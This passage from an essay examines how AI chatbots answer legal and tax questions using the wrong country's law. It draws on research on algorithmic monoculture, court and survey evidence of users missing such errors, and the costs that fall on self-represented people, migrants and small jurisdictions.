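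*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result about hiring. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, with whatever errors the list contains. Its own ranking would have given it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

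Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does best to use it, whatever the other firm does, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither firm used it. The result holds only if the algorithm's advantage is fairly small. If the shared ranking were nearly perfect, both firms would hire well by using it.

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against the fear that a single algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that firms have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill, so about the same number of people end up without one however many algorithms the firms use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

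This defence doesn't carry over to legal advice, because the number of wrong answers isn't fixed. If one employee in Lisbon is told the wrong notice period, that doesn't protect the next, and a popular model could misinform all of them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that some domains, such as film awards, lack the limit that protects job seekers. Every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking could leave more actors without a prize.

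Other parts of their defence do apply. They suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes every decision. Similarly, a Portuguese consumer agency could put 200 questions about Portuguese law to the most popular chatbot and publish the mistakes, though it could hardly test every lawyer and accountant in the country. If the developer corrected a mistake, the correction would reach every user.

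Hedden and Raghavan also show that a shared system can beat separate ones if it combines their information. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. A shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates produced the best hires, slightly ahead of separate rankings. A shared ranking based on a single estimate did worst.

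The legal counterpart would be one model that learns from lawyers in many countries, but it could not simply average what they taught it. The firms were all estimating the same quantity, a candidate's quality, whereas the notice periods in Chicago, London and Munich are different quantities, and their average is wrong in all three cities. A model gains from the lawyers' combined knowledge only if it learns which rule applies where, and training on questions that don't specify a place fails to teach this.

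### Would a user notice?

Some answers based on the wrong country's rules include terms that reveal the mistake. A Canadian who reads about the IRS, the American tax authority, or a 401(k), an American pension plan, may realise that the advice isn't meant for her. Other answers include no such terms. A reader can't tell from the words "You get no notice" whether the answer is describing American law or misstating Portuguese law.

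In *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, Ryan and Hardie put six questions to four early chatbots (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard). The questions were typical of those that people bring to the Open University's free law clinic in Britain. The first answers were often based on American law, often with no mention of this. For most of the questions, the chatbots gave an answer based on English law only after the researchers asked whether any English law covered the problem. The chatbots could draw on some English law, but an ordinary user might not think to specify the place.

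Those chatbots are long out of date, but British judges were still receiving a similar warning in late 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns that current models' answers about the law are often based heavily on US and historic law. It lists American spelling, overseas cases and unfamiliar citations as possible signs that a submission was written with AI. Judges can look for these signs, but the guidance says people without lawyers rarely have the skills to check what a chatbot tells them. The guidance describes a risk the judiciary recognises but does not measure how often it occurs.

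A British tax case from 2023, *Harber v HMRC*, shows how hard the signs are to see without legal training. A taxpayer who represented herself gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions, none of them real, to support her appeal against a penalty. Six of the summaries used the American spelling "favor", which the tribunal noticed and she had not. The summaries contained invented law rather than real American law, but a reader who misses an invented British case is unlikely to catch a real American rule.

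In CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, Darren Lewis, an accountant and partner at a firm in Oakville, Ontario, recalls a business owner who arrived confident about a tax-planning technique that an AI tool had suggested. The client showed the accountants the prompt and the response, not realising that the response was clearly about US tax rules. The technique would not have applied to a Canadian resident and could have caused problems with the client's tax filings.

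The story came from Dext, a company that sells AI bookkeeping software and has an interest in making general chatbots look risky. Dext also commissioned a survey of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers. According to Fintech.ca (2026), half of the accountants said they knew of businesses that had lost money through wrong AI advice. CanadianSME misreports this as 50% of businesses having lost money, but half of the accountants could have given that answer even if only a few businesses had.

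In *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop*, published by the Canadian news site The Logic, Balakrishnan (2026) writes that most of the mistakes the accountants reported involved matters such as business expenses and payroll. The published results do not separate errors involving American rules from other errors. Lewis's account shows that the problem occurs and that a client can miss it, but there is still no reliable estimate of how common it is.

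Differences within a country may be even easier to miss. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the tools in the Which? test often overlooked that rules can differ between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions. A reader in Glasgow who sees pounds, British spelling and a link to a UK website has little reason to suspect that the answer applies only to England.

People who trust AI are less likely to check what it tells them. In a Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults, about half of those who used AI trusted its information to a great or reasonable extent, as did about two thirds of frequent users. Just over one in ten said they always or often relied on it for legal issues, and one in six said the same for financial issues.

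Professionals are better able to notice these errors. Benjamin Alarie, whose company Blue J sells AI tools to accountants, told Balakrishnan that AI is less likely to cause mistakes when accountants use it because they know that tax rules vary by country, province and year. Alarie has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits Lewis's experience, in which the accountants saw at once what the client had missed. The premise that users miss such errors is therefore much stronger for ordinary users than for experts working in their own jurisdiction. An expert advising on foreign law may be no better able to notice them than the client.

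### Who bears the cost

The person who acts on a wrong answer is usually the first to be harmed by it. British taxpayers have little protection even when the chatbot run by HMRC, the tax authority, is wrong. Which? explains that they still owe the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC is bound by its mistaken advice only if it was reasonable to rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The chatbot repeatedly tells users to check the official guidance, so an error is unlikely to excuse them. Someone who relied on ChatGPT would presumably have an even weaker case.

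People without a professional to check the answer are more exposed. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) collected 520 court and tribunal cases from ten countries in which the official record mentions known or suspected use of generative AI. Of the 87 Australian cases, 68 (78%) involved people who represented themselves, and 10 involved lawyers. In serious cases, the consequences included losing the claim or paying the other side's costs. The researchers highlight invented citations, poor reasoning and defective documents, but do not count cases in which the AI tool applied another country's law. Their figures depend on which cases courts publish, but they do show who tends to bring unchecked AI material to court.

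The burden falls on other people as well. Judges and opponents have to read the long, irrelevant documents that AI makes easy to produce. In the Dext survey, 44% of the accountants who had encountered AI mistakes spent up to three hours a month correcting errors from clients' misuse of AI advice, and 38% spent four to ten hours. Either the accountant does this work unpaid or the client pays for it.

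For many users, however, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. Ryan and Hardie cite a 2023 survey in which only 52% of people with a legal problem got professional help. Elizabeth Mulholland, who runs the anti-poverty charity Prosper Canada, told Balakrishnan that Canadians with modest incomes struggle to find reliable tax advice. A chatbot that is usually right could leave them better off on average, even if it sometimes applies American rules. Someone could still miss a deadline because of one of those errors, but the average benefit would be a reason to fix the tool and keep it available.

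Migrants face several of these risks together. They may write in a language that leads the model to answer for the wrong country, be less familiar with the local rules they need to judge the answer, and find it harder to pay for a second opinion. Wang and Suresh suggest that wrong-country answers make unfamiliar institutions even harder to deal with, although they did not measure what happened to users afterwards. A wrong answer could cause the nurse in Toronto to miss a benefit she had paid for.

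The cost of writing rubrics for a jurisdiction does not fall with its population. At Chen and colleagues' rate, 500 tasks would cost about $88,500 for either California, with roughly 39 million people, or Iceland, with about 400,000. That is about a fifth of a cent per resident in California and 22 cents in Iceland. A developer that ranks jurisdictions by likely revenue will reach Iceland late, and until then fewer users there will be able to find and report the model's mistakes. Iceland's government or bar association could commission the 500 rubrics itself and offer them free to every developer, but local lawyers would probably charge more than Chen and colleagues paid, and no developer would be obliged to train on the result.
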